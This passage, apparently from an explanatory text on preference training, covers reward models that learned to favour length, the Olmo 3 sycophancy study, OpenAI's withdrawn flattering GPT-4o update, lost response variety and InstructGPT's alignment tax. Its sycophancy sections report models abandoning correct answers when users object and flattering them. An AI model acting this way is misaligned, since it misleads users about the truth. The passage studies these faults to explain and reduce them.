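Correcting the reward model is difficult because length can be most of what it has learned. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the comparisons on general questions so that longer answers had no advantage, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to guessing. Changing PPO sometimes worked better. On the same questions, rescaling the rewards cut the average response from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter responses still won 49 per cent of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO. The same change reduced quality on the other two datasets, and no method brought length back to the SFT model's level.

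Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the padded or flattering version was rejected. This reduced the reward models' disagreement with people only from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, but it did not harm their overall accuracy on a standard test.

### Agreeing with the user

A model is sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of the truth. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested models for sycophancy with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all of them could answer. After each correct answer, the user objected with one of 11 messages, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that an expert disagreed. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time after SFT and 32 per cent after DPO. Later reinforcement learning did not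 reverse the increase.

No human rater had rewarded the model for giving in to users. Almost half of the DPO data paired a preferred response from Qwen3 32B with a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35 per cent of the time, and reversing the preferences lowered the rate to 0.6 per cent.

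The training examples looked harmless. Hardly any involved a factual dispute, and when only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that response was preferred just 10.6 per cent of the time. Olmo 3 seems to have learned a general difference between the two Qwen models that no single example showed. Removing 60,000 suspect examples did not help. Choosing the preferred responses from a larger pool of models may work better. Tülu 3's developers did this, and sycophancy fell slightly during their DPO stage. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

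These results show a risk of learning from contrasts, but they don't show whether people reward flattery. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, human judges chose the more flattering version about half the time, so they did little to discourage flattery. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, which suggests that replacing human raters with AI could make flattery worse.

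User ratings can also have this effect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of its release because it was too flattering and agreeable. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A user who enjoys agreement may give a thumbs-up without knowing that the answer is wrong.

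### Less variety

A model trained on preferences tends to give similar responses when given the same prompt repeatedly. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk and colleagues compared SFT with RLHF on summarization and instruction following. The RLHF models performed better on inputs unlike the training data, but their responses were much less varied.

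Under the reweighting rule, a slight majority preference can crowd out the alternatives. Suppose a starting model writes in two styles equally often, and 55 per cent of raters prefer the first, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2 points. With β at 1, the best policy uses the first style 55 per cent of the time, matching the raters. The share rises to 60 per cent with β at 0.5 and 98 per cent with β at 0.05. OpenAI used a β of 0.02 for InstructGPT, although a policy in training usually stops well short of this theoretical optimum.

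The remaining 45 per cent of raters would then almost never get the style they prefer. SFT would produce both styles in the same proportions as the demonstrations, which is useful when the difference is a matter of taste.

A larger β preserves more variety but also weakens the correction of real faults. Losing variety doesn't matter when a question has one right answer, such as the capital of Tanzania, but it does when someone asks for ten story ideas and gets ten versions of the same one.

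### InstructGPT's losses on benchmarks

OpenAI found that reinforcement learning made GPT-3 worse at several tasks that its raters had not judged. The researchers called this loss an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing in updates on pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF only | RLHF with pretraining updates |
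|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD 2.0) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need arithmetic or sorting (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing pretraining examples into RLHF training recovered almost all of the lost performance on SQuAD, and on HellaSwag the resulting model did better than GPT-3. It still trailed GPT-3 on DROP and translation. Raters liked the models trained this way about as much as those trained with RLHF only, but the method required eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning samples. On a smaller model, even raising the KL penalty to 100 times its usual strength instead did not restore the lost scores, and it sharply reduced the reward.

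SFT had also lowered three of the four scores, so some of the decline comes from fine-tuning on a narrower set of tasks, whatever the method. RLHF without the repair made the drops on SQuAD and translation several times larger.

### Faults that demonstrations share

Developers cannot avoid these biases by returning to demonstrations, because people and chatbots also write long-winded, flattering or one-sided examples. Olmo 3 already gave in to 12 per cent of objections before DPO. When Blank and colleagues trained it further with SFT on the preferred responses from the DPO data, sycophancy also rose, but less than half as much as with DPO.

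SFT may have more influence than preference training on the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on contested subjects at many points during training. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, SFT on conversations with GPT-3.5, which tends to avoid taking sides, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca's data raised the share of answers in favour of immigration by 15 points.

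Later preference training on a standard dataset usually changed these opinions less, because the preferred and rejected responses expressed similar views. But on climate change, PPO lowered the share of neutral answers by 18 points. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two responses took different sides, preference training could change a model's opinions substantially.

SFT tends to reproduce a fault about as often as it occurs in the demonstrations, while preference training can make a model write long responses consistently even when raters only slightly prefer them. Biased comparisons can therefore do more harm than biased demonstrations, but the same effect also lets preference training remove a fault that SFT would reproduce.

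Preference training therefore replaces one imperfect target with another, and part of its measured lead over SFT comes from biases in the new target. More demonstrations would not necessarily have closed the gap. In AlpacaFarm, increasing demonstrations from 10,000 to 52,000 made responses 38 per cent longer, but the win rate with human raters went from 44 to 41 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Further SFT on the responses that raters had preferred gave a win rate of 38 per cent. PPO, which started from the model trained on 10,000 demonstrations, reached 55 per cent.
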